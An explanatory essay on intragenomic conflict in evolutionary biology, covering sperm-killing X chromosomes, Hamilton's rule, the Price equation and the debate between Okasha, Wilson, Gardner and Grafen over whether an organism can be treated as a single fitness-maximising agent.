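# Intragenomic conflict and whether an organism can be treated as a single agent

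## Genes, fitness and talk of organisms as agents

Intragenomic conflict arises when natural selection favours genes within one organism that push the same trait in different directions. It matters to biology partly because biologists often explain an animal's traits as if the animal were a person with a single aim, to survive and leave offspring. This approach works well for wings, nests and warning calls but fails for some traits, and biologists and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give those failures.

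One such trait occurs in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all their Y-bearing sperm. Such a male passes this X to all his offspring and never has a fertile son (Price, Verspoor and Wedell 2019, *Ancient gene drives*). He also makes fewer sperm than other males. The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses this case in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) because the usual question, what the trait does for the animal, has no good answer. Losing half his sperm does not help the fly. The trait spread because it puts more copies of that X chromosome into the next generation.

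### How genes pass from parent to offspring

A gene is a stretch of DNA that can affect a trait, and a chromosome is a long DNA molecule that carries many genes. A gene's position on its chromosome is its locus, and the different versions of the gene that can occupy that position are its alleles. A gene copy is a single physical instance of an allele, so a population of a thousand flies may contain hundreds of copies of the same allele. Most animals and many plants have two copies of each gene, one from the mother and one from the father. The two copies may be the same allele or different ones.

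Friberg, Stewart and Rice (2011), in *Empirical Evidence for Son-Killing X Chromosomes and the Operation of SA-Zygotic Drive*, trace a basic conflict to the fact that whenever a parent has two different alleles at a locus, each gamete (sperm or egg) receives only one of them.

Meiosis, the cell division that produces gametes, ordinarily separates an organism's two copies of a gene so that each has a half chance of entering any given gamete. This is Mendel's law of segregation, and Ågren and Clark (2018) note in *Selfish genetic elements* that it is why meiosis is described as "fair". An allele that cannot get into more than half of its carrier's gametes can normally become more common only by causing its carriers, or their relatives, to leave more offspring.

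Drive is the exception: transmission of a gene or chromosome to more than its fair half of the offspring or working gametes. Take the sex chromosomes of the fly. Females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. Sperm that carry the X produce daughters, and sperm that carry the Y produce sons. Suppose an ordinary male sires 100 offspring. About 50 of them receive his X. Now suppose that a male with the sperm-killing X sires only 80, because he has fewer sperm. All 80 are daughters and all 80 receive his X. The fly has lost a fifth of his offspring, while his X chromosome has left 80 copies where an ordinary one would have left 50. On these terms the chromosome gains as long as its carrier sires more than half the normal number. (The figures are invented, and the true loss may be smaller: Price and colleagues report that these males still supply enough sperm to keep their mates highly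 fertile.)

Ågren and Clark use the term selfish genetic element for a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if it is useless or harmful to the organism. In *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) describe such elements as widespread across the tree of life. Biologists long regarded them as curiosities.

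Some genes never follow Mendel's law. The genes discussed so far sit on chromosomes in the cell's nucleus, but mitochondria, the structures in the cytoplasm that supply the cell with usable energy, have a small set of their own. Usually only the mother transmits these genes, through the egg, so in most species a male's mitochondrial genes are not passed on, however many offspring he has. The X chromosome falls between the two patterns, since a mother passes an X to both sons and daughters while a father passes his only to daughters. Where the sexes are equally common, an X spends two thirds of its time in females.

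### Fitness, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

An organism's fitness is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in fitness because they carry different alleles, and the alleles of the fitter ones become more common.

Counting offspring is sometimes too crude a measure of fitness, as the sperm-killing X shows. Every fly has one father and one mother, so the males in a population together have as many offspring as the females. If females outnumber males by three to one, the average male leaves three times as many offspring as the average female. A father with only daughters then has far fewer grandchildren than a father with the same number of sons. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* (2023), a study of sex-chromosome conflict in a related fly, states the general result that parents in many animals do best by investing equally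 in sons and daughters. A male that has lost his Y-bearing sperm cannot do that, and the more common the sperm-killing X becomes, the more his lack of sons reduces his number of grandchildren.

Fitness also leaves out relatives. A gene that causes an animal to feed its sister may reduce the animal's own offspring and still spread, because the sister may carry a copy of the same gene. The biologist William D. Hamilton put this into a formula in 1964. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it in its simple form: natural selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if

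*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the fitness cost to the individual that performs the behaviour, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Relatedness, *r*, is the weight given to the recipient's offspring in the sum, and it depends on the chance of shared gene copies. For full siblings, fair meiosis makes *r* = 1/2. Any gene copy in one sibling came from one of the two parents, say the mother. She had two copies at that locus and was equally likely to pass either one to the second sibling, so the chance that the second sibling received the same copy is one half.

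If an animal gives up one offspring of its own so that its full sibling can raise three more, then *rb* − *c* = (1/2 × 3) − 1 = 1/2, which is above zero, so selection favours the help. If the sibling gained only two extra offspring, *rb* − *c* would be zero. Counting copies of the helper's gene gives the same result. Giving up one offspring loses half a copy on average, since each offspring has a half chance of inheriting the gene. The sibling has a half chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, each of its three extra offspring has a half chance of inheriting it. The average gain is therefore 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or three quarters of a copy, which leaves a net gain of a quarter of a copy.

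A common puzzle about this reasoning is that members of a species share most of their DNA whether or not they are kin. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the standard correction, which measures similarity against the population average, so that genes everybody shares do not count towards relatedness: *R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*), where *Q* is the chance that the two individuals share the allele and *Q̄* is the chance that two random members of the population do. Suppose that *Q̄* is 0.2. A sibling's copy from the same parent matches by descent half the time, and in the other half it matches by coincidence one time in five, so *Q* is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the same as the chance of a match by descent.

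Inclusive fitness is an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. The simple form of Hamilton's 1964 rule usually comes with assumptions, chiefly that selection is weak and that costs and benefits add up. These assumptions may matter less than they seem to. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes an experiment on robots with artificial genomes that violated most of them, and the rule still predicted the outcome accurately. What the rule explains is more open to dispute. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) points out that its most general form covers every case of natural selection, including those where relatedness (*r*) is zero, and that a rule so abstract may do little to explain why any particular behaviour evolved.

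The one half in these sums comes from fair meiosis, so a gene that escapes fair meiosis has a different *r*. Suppose a rare allele gets into nine tenths of a parent's gametes, so that if one sibling has received it, the other has too with probability 0.9. Suppose also that helping reduces an animal's own offspring by one and increases its sibling's by 1.5. For the driving allele the sum is (0.9 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.35, so selection on that allele favours helping. For an ordinary gene on another chromosome of the same animal it is (0.5 × 1.5) − 1 = −0.25, so selection on that gene opposes helping. How much the animal should help its sibling therefore depends on which gene's *r* is used. This made-up example is a minimal case of intragenomic conflict.

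### Organisms described as agents

A biologist may say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. This is agential thinking, which explains an evolved thing's traits as if it were an agent with goals, interests and strategies. The explanation is shorthand for the claim that swallows which flew south in the past left more surviving offspring than those that stayed, so the tendency to fly south became common. Such shorthand is respectable in biology, and researchers who study animal behaviour regularly model animals as if each were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen, whom Okasha quotes, describes an organism's traits as an instrument that it uses in pursuit of a "maximand", the quantity an agent is described as trying to maximise.

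None of this implies that the animal has the goal in mind. Okasha's example is the worker honeybee that eats eggs laid by other workers. Saying that she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead is a fair summary of why the behaviour evolved, but it is false as a description of what goes on in the bee, because her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid for her to have such a goal. Some population geneticists would rather avoid such language altogether, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith grants that it helps in some contexts but calls it a trap. Ågren and Patten (2022) report these objections in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, but defend the language on condition that a mathematical model backs up whatever the metaphor suggests.

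Biologists already use "function" as a more cautious term than "goal". A trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Okasha's reason for also speaking of goals is that functions belong to individual traits, whereas goals belong to the whole organism. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. The stag himself can be said to be trying to win mates, with his antlers, his roar and his fighting as means to that end. To speak of his goal is therefore to claim something about how his traits fit together, which a list of their functions leaves out.

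The loss of Y-bearing sperm has a functional explanation, because selection favoured it for promoting transmission of the X. But no goal of the fly's explains why he destroys half his sperm. Okasha warns that a biologist who studied sperm production in these flies on the assumption that each fly is a fully unified agent would not understand what he saw.

Another figure of speech treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that nature "chose" the longer beak or that evolution "designed" the eye. This section concerns only talk of organisms as agents. Okasha accepts that organisms can behave in goal-directed ways but denies that the process that produced them has a goal, and the sperm-killing X gives a strong reason for the denial. If such a chromosome spread unchecked through every male of a species, there would soon be no males, and the species would die out. According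 to Ågren and Clark, the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson recognized this as early as 1928. Selection has no foresight, so at each step the X that leaves more copies becomes more common, whereas a designer who cared about flies would have stopped it long before the species died out.

### The paradox of the organism

Explanations that treat the organism as an agent have been very successful. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* lists foraging, parental care, sexual selection and cooperation among the subjects that biologists have explained by assuming that organisms behave as if they were maximising their fitness. However, selfish genetic elements, found in everything from simple microbes to complex animals, can pull traits away from the values that would be best for the organism. The paper describes the success of the assumption and the evidence for these elements as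 a contradiction between major branches of evolutionary biology.

The difficulty is usually called the paradox of the organism, after *Parasites, desiderata lists and the paradox of the organism* (1990), an article by the biologist Richard Dawkins that discusses meiotic drive. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, define it as the observation that organisms seem to function as coherent, purposeful wholes although selfish genetic elements and cancer cells could erode them from within. J. Arvid Ågren and Manus Patten also used the phrase as the title of a volume they edited (Harvard University Press, 2025), with chapters by biologists and philosophers. The contributors disagree about whether the conflict is real. According to a Publishers Weekly review (2025), one chapter argues that conflict between an organism and its parts is only a metaphor,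 and that a selfish part such as a cancer should count as separate from the organism.

The question is whether, and how far, biologists can treat an organism as a single agent when some of its genes spread at its expense. Hardly anyone disputes the account of the fly given above, but there are three main positions on what it means for the swallow and the stag.

Okasha holds that an organism can be treated as an agent only to the extent that its traits evolved to serve one overall goal, which requires its genes to have the same, or nearly the same, evolutionary interests. Defenders of the view that organisms maximise fitness, including Thomas Scott and Stuart West, reply that selfish elements seldom distort traits for long, because selection on the rest of the genome favours genes that suppress them. Dawkins made the gene's-eye view famous, and David Haig has applied it to conflicts within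 the genome. On this view the agents are the genes, since an organism lasts for one generation and only its genes pass to the next.

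## Okasha's condition that an organism's parts share one goal

When a meerkat sees danger, it gives a warning call. A biologist can describe the call's function, or can say that the meerkat wants to warn its companions. Okasha argues that the second description carries an extra commitment about the animal as a whole, which is that its parts share one goal. He makes this a condition for treating an organism as an agent.

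### From functions to goals

A biologist can work out what a meerkat's warning call is for without knowing how the meerkat digs, keeps warm or finds a mate. But if its digging worked against the goal its call served, nobody could say what the meerkat as a whole was trying to do, even though each trait might still have a function.

Treating an organism as an agent requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its different traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Finding food, keeping warm and mating are sub-goals, and the traits are means of reaching them.

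Traits evolve complementary functions when the genes behind them have the same evolutionary interests, so that whatever leaves more copies of one gene also leaves more copies of the others. Genes that gain from different outcomes can produce traits that work against each other. A biologist may therefore describe an animal as an agent only if intragenomic conflict is largely absent.

Okasha takes the idea of unity from human agency, where he finds two components. The first is coherence, which means that a person's goals should support one another, or at least not plainly clash. Someone who is saving every spare pound for a house but also wants an expensive holiday each month lacks coherence. The second is instrumental rationality, which means that the person's actions should tend to further those goals. Someone who wants only the house but gambles the deposit away for no reason fails this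 test. Everybody has lapses of both kinds, but if a person's lapses are too many or too serious, other people can no longer make sense of the person's actions and, in the extreme, cannot even say what the person believes.

Philosophers of psychology distinguish descriptions of a person from descriptions of the person's parts. For example, the cerebral cortex processes visual information, but the person sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. Okasha compares functions to descriptions of the parts, and goals and preferences to descriptions of the person. Biologists can always ask what a trait evolved to do, but they can ask what the organism wants only to the extent that its traits work toward the same goal.

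### Three ways for unity to break down

The male fruit fly with the sperm-killing X lacks coherence, because the loss of half his sperm works against the reproductive success that his mating behaviour and most of his other traits promote. Okasha calls this a partial disunity of purpose and compares the fly to a person whose goals conflict.

His second example is an ant infected by a parasitic worm, the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves its survival and reproduction, but its nightly climb works against both, as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals. Coherence fails here too, although the ant's own genes need not be in conflict.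 The condition therefore excludes manipulation by another organism as well as intragenomic conflict.

One could object that the climb is the fluke's trait, since only the fluke's genes gain from it, and that the ant's own traits are therefore unified. Publishers Weekly reports a similar argument by one biologist, who counts a cancer as separate from the organism. But if biologists may exclude every trait that fails to serve the organism's fitness, every organism will count as perfectly unified, and the condition will rule nothing out. The argument also fits the fly poorly, because the sperm-killing chromosome is his own and carries genes he needs to live.

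The last of the three examples is hypothetical, though Okasha says it is less far-fetched than it sounds. A gene active in female mice makes a mother kill any pup in her litter that lacks a copy of it. To use invented numbers, say the mother has one copy, the father has none, and four of their eight pups carry the gene. Normally two carriers and two non-carriers would survive to adulthood. If she kills the four non-carriers, the carriers get all the milk, and three of them survive. The gene then has three surviving copies instead of two, so it can spread, but the mother has three surviving offspring instead of four. A gene on another chromosome has an even chance of being in any given pup, so its expected number of surviving copies falls from two to one and a half. Selection on genes on other chromosomes would therefore favour suppressing the killer gene, as Okasha notes.

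An animal that kills its young can still be treated as an agent. Female rats kill malformed pups, and biologists explain this by saying that the mother knows these pups will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. This is shorthand for a true claim about selection, because mothers that saved their resources left more surviving young. Saying that the mouse "wants" to be rid of pups without the gene is not shorthand for any such claim. In Okasha's view, the mouse is not instrumentally rational, because she has the goal of leaving surviving offspring and acts against it.

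The mouse and the fly probably do not differ in this way. Each loses reproductive output to the benefit of a piece of its own DNA. One could equally say that the mouse has a second goal, spreading the gene, or that the fly has only one goal and acts against it. The argument does not need the distinction, because the agent description fails for a trait if either component fails.

### Why the description usually works

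If such cases were typical, agential thinking would be useless. Okasha accepts that many species have some intragenomic conflict, but holds that organisms have for the most part evolved ways to suppress it. He lists fair meiosis, which stops a gene from gaining an advantage over its partner when gametes form; the inheritance of mitochondria and similar structures from only one parent, which prevents two unrelated sets from competing inside the same offspring; and programmed cell death, which destroys cells that might otherwise multiply at the body's expense. These arrangements can create conflicts of their own. Mitochondrial genes that pass only through eggs, for instance, do not benefit from pollen, and in some plants they cause male sterility.

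The list rests on the principle that internal conflict tends to weaken any larger unit, whether it is made of genes, cells or animals. Okasha adds the conceptual point that suppressing this conflict, which holds a body together, also makes it possible to describe the body as an agent with a goal.

Okasha answers the suspicion that talk of what animals want is an empty metaphor by arguing that the traits of most organisms do fit together, because conflict within the genome is usually suppressed. He calls this fit a "real pattern in nature". A biologist who thinks of a stag as trying to win mates will expect a newly discovered trait to fit in with the antlers and the roar. A bare list of functions gives no reason to expect this.

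Okasha's answer relies on the claim that an organism's parts usually share one goal, which he supports by citing the mechanisms that suppress conflict and the evident cohesion of organisms. He does not estimate how much conflict remains despite these mechanisms, and without such an estimate we cannot use his condition to determine which organisms qualify as single agents.

### Wilson's objections

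Okasha had already defended the condition in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In a review with the same title, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson argues that the condition is either too strict or too loose to serve its purpose.

Okasha writes in the book that an organism has unity of purpose when its traits evolved because they contribute to "a single overall goal", and that without this unity it "cannot be regarded as agent-like". Taken literally, this condition disqualifies an organism if even one trait is an exception. Wilson doubts that any organism would pass, given what biologists know about meiotic drive and genomic imprinting (the expression of some genes according to which parent they came from). He also rejects the claim that treating a disunified organism as an agent always hinders understanding. He considers it false as a description and suggests reading it as advice.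 The fly example supports him, since a biologist can explain the courtship of a male with the sperm-killing X in the ordinary way and be wrong only about his sperm.

Wilson recognises that Okasha does not intend the strict reading and allows for some disunity. Wilson's second objection is to the looser reading. The condition is supposed to tell biologists when they must treat an organism's genes, rather than the organism, as agents. Okasha's example is a plant whose mitochondrial genes make it male-sterile. He says that sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be a goal of those genes, because it helps them get into future generations. Wilson asks why the plant should lose its standing as an agent. One could say that it allows the genes to pursue their goal, that it "tolerates" some parts that work badly, or that it has decided on the whole to put up with male sterility. People often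 describe one another in this way, and a person who puts up with their own bad habits is still considered an agent. If unity need not be complete, the biologist does not have to treat the genes as the agents instead.

Wilson makes the same point with the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. Workers that carry two different alleles of a gene called *Gp-9* behead queens that have two copies of one of them. Queens with two copies of the other allele are not viable, so the killing leaves only queens that carry both. Biologists class this as a greenbeard effect, in which an allele gives its carriers a recognisable sign and makes them treat others according to whether they have it. The workers are the ones that smell the difference and attack, and Wilson sees no obvious reason not to describe them as the agents, although it is also natural to describe the allele as eliminating its rival. In his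 view, biologists should extend agency to genes only where they have to, not wherever it is possible.

### How far Okasha can answer

Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, quotes a later passage of Okasha's book according to which an organism ceases to be agent-like "to the extent that" its traits do not serve one goal. That wording makes unity a matter of degree. Okasha's 2022 article likewise requires "sufficient unity" and says that conflict must be absent "or nearly enough". The article also says that the genes behind an organism's traits must have identical interests, which suggests that unity must be complete. But only the graded reading fits his examples, because he says that the unity of the fly and the ant breaks down in part.

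Allowing agency to come in degrees raises the other objection. One reply uses Okasha's example of a honeybee, whose "goal" is only shorthand for why her behaviour evolved. On this view, a description of something as an agent is only as good as the claim about selection that it abbreviates, and Wilson's descriptions can be tested by checking those claims.

As a claim about selection, "the plant tolerates male sterility" might mean that plants which suppressed the mitochondrial genes left no more offspring than plants which did not, perhaps because suppression itself reduced fitness. That would be a substantial, testable claim, and it would help to explain why sterility persists in the species. A biologist may therefore say that the plant tolerates sterility, but the phrase presupposes that sterility already exists. Only the interests of the mitochondrial genes, which gained from sterility,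 explain why it appeared and spread.

In the fire ant case, by contrast, whether the worker's goals explain her attack depends on facts about the ants. If beheading these queens raises a worker's inclusive fitness, then "the worker wants them dead" is shorthand for a true explanation, and Wilson is right that nobody needs to treat the allele as an agent. If the attack helps only the allele while harming the worker's other genes, then saying she "wants" the queens dead describes the attack without explaining it. Okasha's condition helps biologists identify what to investigate, but it does not force them to change levels.

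Part of Wilson's objection still holds. If unity comes in degrees, two biologists could agree on every fact about a plant and still disagree about whether it is unified enough to count as an agent, and Okasha offers no threshold. The condition is easier to apply clearly to single traits than to whole organisms. But Okasha's argument for it starts from the claim that goals, unlike functions, belong to the whole organism, so applying it to one trait at a time fits poorly with that argument. The comparison with people reduces this difficulty somewhat, since a woman with one compulsion she cannot explain is still an agent in the rest of her life, and her friends know which of her actions not to explain by her aims. Biologists who care only whether the agent description is useful may not mind the missing threshold. Andy Gardner, whom Veit quotes, holds that usefulness is what justifies a scientific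 concept.

### Whether people have a maternal and a paternal self

Okasha compares organisms with people, but his claim is separate from the idea that conflict among a person's genes causes conflict in the person's mind. Hamilton raised this possibility in 1987, when he wrote that humans are "not even in principle the consistent wholes" that some philosophers would like. The biologist Robert Trivers goes further in *Genetic conflict within the individual* (2009), saying that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

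His argument rests on imprinting. If a gene is active only when it comes from the mother, selection can shape its effects according to relatedness through the mother alone. Your relatedness to a half-sibling who shares only your mother is 1/4 for an ordinary gene, 1/2 for a gene active only when it comes from your mother, and zero for a gene active only when it comes from your father.

Trivers applies this to a woman deciding whether to have children with her mother's brother's son. Her maternal genes have a relatedness of 1/4 to the cousin. A child with an unrelated man would have a relatedness of 1/2 to those genes, and a child with the cousin would have 5/8, because the cousin passes on half of his 1/4. Trivers estimates that inbreeding lowers the child's quality by perhaps 5 per cent. The cousin's child is worth about 0.59 to her maternal genes (0.95 × 5/8), against 0.50 for the other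 man's child. The cousin is unrelated to her paternal genes, so his child is worth only 0.475 to them. On these figures, selection on the two sets of genes favours opposite choices, and Trivers finds it easy to imagine the two sides arguing inside her.

Haig reaches a similar idea by asking why some decisions take effort. If natural selection had built a person as a computer for maximising fitness, the computer would score the options and pick the highest, and it is not obvious why that should ever feel like a struggle. He allows that some inner conflict may be only apparent, and that some may reflect the limits of what selection can perfect. But he suggests that some may be a real disagreement about ends between different agents within the mind.

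Evidence linking conflict between genes to conflict within a person's mind is thin. Researchers made mouse embryos that mixed normal cells with cells whose genes came entirely from males or entirely from females. Cells with only male-derived genes contributed more to the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, and little to the cortex, while cells with only female-derived genes did the reverse. Trivers imagines a quarrel between a cortex that cares about family and a hypothalamus that wants to eat. Yet in a book with Austin Burt he called the meaning of such findings "mostly obscure", and Haig wrote that they allowed only "wild speculations". David Spurrett cites both remarks in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016).

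Spurrett argues that genetic conflict, even if real, does not imply that there are agents inside the organism. Suppose a baby's paternal genes favour more crying, to get more from the mother, and its maternal genes favour less. The baby ends up with some tendency to cry, which may not be the best one for the genome as a whole but is consistent. Similarly, if genes build a single system for choosing actions, rival genes may strengthen or weaken particular preferences as they build it, but the result is still one set of preferences.

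A brain with several systems does not necessarily contain rival agents. The body detects heat and cold with separate sensors, but nobody supposes that those sensors have opposing goals. Spurrett does allow that if a brain region happens to promote behaviour that suits the paternal genes, imprinting might enlarge it, and its size would then partly reflect a genetic conflict. But he thinks it implausible that imprinting, which works by turning genes up or down, could build a whole inner self.

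Okasha calls the proposal of Trivers and Haig "interesting though speculative" and takes no position on it. His own claim is about what biologists presuppose when they say that an organism wants or tries to do something. He does not claim that a disunited genome leads to a disunited mind. He returned to the comparison in "Internal Conflict in Genomes and in Persons", his chapter in the volume that Ågren and Patten edited.

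Spurrett's crying baby helps show that the two claims are independent. The baby has one settled disposition and no inner conflict, but if paternal and maternal genes pulled its crying in different directions, then the crying did not evolve for one overall goal, and in that respect the baby lacks unity of purpose in Okasha's sense. Conversely, a man may agonise over whether to finish his work or go to bed because his habit conflicts with his plan, even if the same choice would benefit all his genes.

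## The organism as a fitness maximiser once internal competition is suppressed

Okasha holds that biologists should describe an organism as an agent only if its genes have nearly the same interests, but he gives no way to calculate whether they do. Alan Grafen, Andy Gardner and Stuart West start instead from the mathematics of natural selection. In their view, an organism behaves as if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, and Grafen and Gardner have tried to prove when this description is justified. Grafen calls the project formal Darwinism and explains in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) that it aims to give mathematical form to Darwin's argument that mechanical processes of inheritance and reproduction can produce the appearance of design.

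### A goal, whether or not the organism reaches it

Grafen's main tool is the optimisation program, a device from economics. It consists of the strategies open to an agent and a score for each one, and the agent's goal is to get the highest score. For a swallow, the strategies might be the possible dates for flying south, and the score for each date would be the expected inclusive fitness of a swallow that leaves then. The program describes the swallow's problem without implying that the swallow has solved it, so a bird that leaves a week late has the same goal as one that leaves on the best day.

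In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) distinguishes "weak" adaptationism, the claim that natural selection gives organisms apparent purposes, from "strong" adaptationism, the claim that organisms are entirely optimal, which he considers plainly false. An organism can have an apparent purpose without being optimal, just as a broken watch, in William Paley's example, shows in its workings what it is for. Researchers still calculate the optimum because it gives them a definite prediction to compare with real animals. A marked mismatch usually means that they have missed something about the animal's biology, and they adjust the model.

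Calculating an optimum requires knowing whose goal counts and what that goal is. Gardner derives both from Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so the change due to natural selection is always towards higher fitness. Because the variance is between individuals, Gardner concludes that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is its own fitness.

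The theorem does not imply that a population's average fitness rises. Suppose selfish animals leave more offspring than generous ones. Selection makes selfishness more common, so every animal has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness can fall from one generation to the next. Each animal still does better by being selfish, so an observer who assumes that individuals maximise their own fitness will correctly predict the direction of change. Grafen likewise insists that fitness maximisation differs from a gradient or Lyapunov function, which describes a system that always moves uphill, or never back, on some quantity.

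A gene may be associated with high fitness only because its carriers have helpful relatives who also carry it. Gardner therefore switches to inclusive fitness, which excludes what an individual's social partners did for it and so depends on what the individual itself does. Fisher's theorem also holds for inclusive fitness, so the organism is still the agent, and this is what it maximises.

### Gardner's defence of the agent concept

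Gardner (2019) replied directly to Okasha's book in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. Okasha had remarked that scientists do not usually gain by treating things as if they had attributes they lack. Gardner answers that they do it all the time. For example, ecologists who study population cycles in rabbits find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with an imaginary part, and other models contain point masses and perfectly straight lines. He judges an idea by whether it helps scientists make testable predictions.

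Gardner argues that a trait can have an optimum only if some agent has a goal that the trait could serve better or worse. The agent concept also helps because people are good at reasoning about agents. Logical problems that defeat most people become easy when rephrased in terms of agents with goals, and Gardner thinks biologists notice more when they can ask what an animal would do to achieve its ends. He adds that evolutionary biologists seldom ask whether one feature of one animal is optimal, and mostly want to explain why genes, individuals, populations or species differ.

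This defence does not remove the need for something like Okasha's condition. Gardner himself says that where an individual's interests differ from its group's, it matters which of them the biologist treats as the agent, and that evolutionary theory should inform the choice. The same holds for an organism and its genes. To explain why a male *Drosophila pseudoobscura* destroys half his sperm, a researcher following Gardner's method would look for the missing biology and find the driving X chromosome. But the chromosome's success is distinct from the fly's, so the prediction would then come from a model with more than one interest.

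### The Price equation

Grafen and Gardner need a mathematical statement of natural selection that can be compared with an optimisation program, and they use an equation published by George Price in the early 1970s. It applies to any population whose members live in groups. Each member has a score, *p*, for some allele. Each also has a relative fitness, *w*, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The expected change in the average score is

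Δ*p̄* = cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E[cov(*wᵢⱼ*, *pᵢⱼ*)],

where *i* stands for a group and *j* for a member of it. A covariance (cov) is the average of *w* × *p* minus the average *w* times the average *p*, and it is positive when individuals or groups with more of the allele leave more offspring. The term on the left of the plus sign uses group averages and measures between-group selection. The other term works out the covariance inside each group and then averages it across groups (E), which gives within-group selection.

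Biologists usually apply this split to animals in colonies or herds, but the arithmetic also works if an organism's two copies of a gene are treated as a group. In an example with invented numbers, two alleles, D and d, each make up half the gene copies in a population. D harms organisms that have two copies of it. In organisms that have one copy, it drives, entering 90 per cent of their gametes.

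| Genotype | Share of population | Score *p* | Fitness | Relative fitness *w* | Gametes with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Dd | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 90% |
| dd | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0% |

Dividing each fitness by the average, 0.8, gives the relative fitness *w*. The average of *w* × *p* is (1/4 × 0.25 × 1) + (1/2 × 1.25 × 0.5) = 0.375. The average *w* is 1 and the average *p* is 0.5, so the covariance for selection between organisms is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. Organisms that carry D leave fewer offspring on average, which would reduce the frequency of D from 0.5 to 0.375 if meiosis were fair.

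Selection within organisms happens only in Dd, because the two gene copies in a DD or dd organism are the same. A Dd organism has a relative fitness of 1.25, which is the average for its two gene copies. But the D copy gets into nine times as many gametes as the d copy, so their relative fitnesses are 2.25 and 0.25. The covariance within each Dd organism is (2.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/2 − (1.25 × 0.5) = 0.5. Half the organisms are Dd, so the population average is +0.25.

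The two terms add up to +0.125, so the frequency of D rises from 0.5 to 0.625 even though D harms organisms. If mating is random and D drives in both sexes, its frequency keeps rising every generation. The population approaches a state in which every organism has two copies of D and a fifth of the fitness it would have without them.

V. C. Wynne-Edwards, an early advocate of group adaptation, recognised that selection could favour different things within and between groups, but felt that selection between groups must completely cancel selection within them. *Multilevel Selection and Cancer* (Gardner 2024) cites this as an example of the confusion the subject has caused. The equation does not guarantee this outcome, because whether D spreads depends on the sizes of the two terms. If D entered only 60 per cent of the gametes of Dd organisms, the within-organism term would be +0.0625, too small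 to offset −0.125, and D would decline.

### Six links between selection and optimisation

In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists may regard a whole group as an agent, or "superorganism". They treated the group as the agent, its phenotype (its observable traits) as the strategy, and its expected reproductive success as the quantity it tries to maximise. They then looked for six correspondences, or logical links, between how well the agents are doing and how selection changes gene frequencies. Grafen had already derived such links for individual organisms.

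| | If… | then… | Clonal groups | No competition within groups | Any groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | all agents are optimal | no gene is expected to change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
| II | all agents are optimal | no rare new variant can spread | holds | holds | fails |
| III | all agents are equally suboptimal | no gene is expected to change in frequency | holds | holds | fails |
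| IV | all agents are equally suboptimal | some rare new variant can spread | holds | fails | fails |
| V | agents differ in how well they do | each gene's expected change is its covariance with the agents' relative scores | holds | holds | fails |
| VI | no gene is expected to change and no rare variant can spread | all agents are optimal | holds | fails | fails |

All six links hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. Selection within a group requires genetic differences between its members, and clones have none, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero and only selection between groups remains. Gardner and Grafen found no mathematical difference in this respect between a clonal group and an individual organism.

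The within-group term is also zero if the members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen call this repression of competition. Chance may still give one member more offspring than another, and some members may even be sterile, as long as nobody's genes improve their odds. One of their examples is worker policing in honeybees, where workers destroy eggs laid by other workers. Another is fair meiosis, which on this account represses competition between an organism's two copies of a gene by giving each the same chance of being passed on.

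If neither condition holds, all of the links fail. The driving allele D shows how they fail when the agent is an organism. Based on the fitness of whole organisms alone, link V implies that the frequency of D should fall by 0.125, but it rises by 0.125. If D were harmless, all the organisms could be optimal, and D would still rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in one generation, contrary to link I. In a population of healthy dd organisms, a rare harmful D would be found almost entirely in Dd organisms, which suffer no harm, and would multiply by 1.8 per generation, contrary to link II.

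Link IV fails for D too. Once D has taken over, all organisms are equally badly off. If the healthy allele d reappeared by mutation, a Dd organism would leave five times as many offspring as its neighbours but pass d to only one in ten of them, instead of the usual half. Each copy of d would therefore only replace itself on average, so d would not spread, but a suppressor of D elsewhere in the genome might.

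### Why repressing competition is not quite enough

According to Link IV, a population whose agents are all equally suboptimal can be improved because some rare variant would spread. This may be false under repression of competition, even though no group member gains at another's expense. A better group phenotype might require several members to carry a new variant, but a rare variant usually occurs in only one member of a group. Gardner and Grafen note that there is no guarantee that the variants "will arrange themselves together in groups" in the way required. Clonal groups avoid this problem because when a mutant founds a clone, the other members are copies of it.

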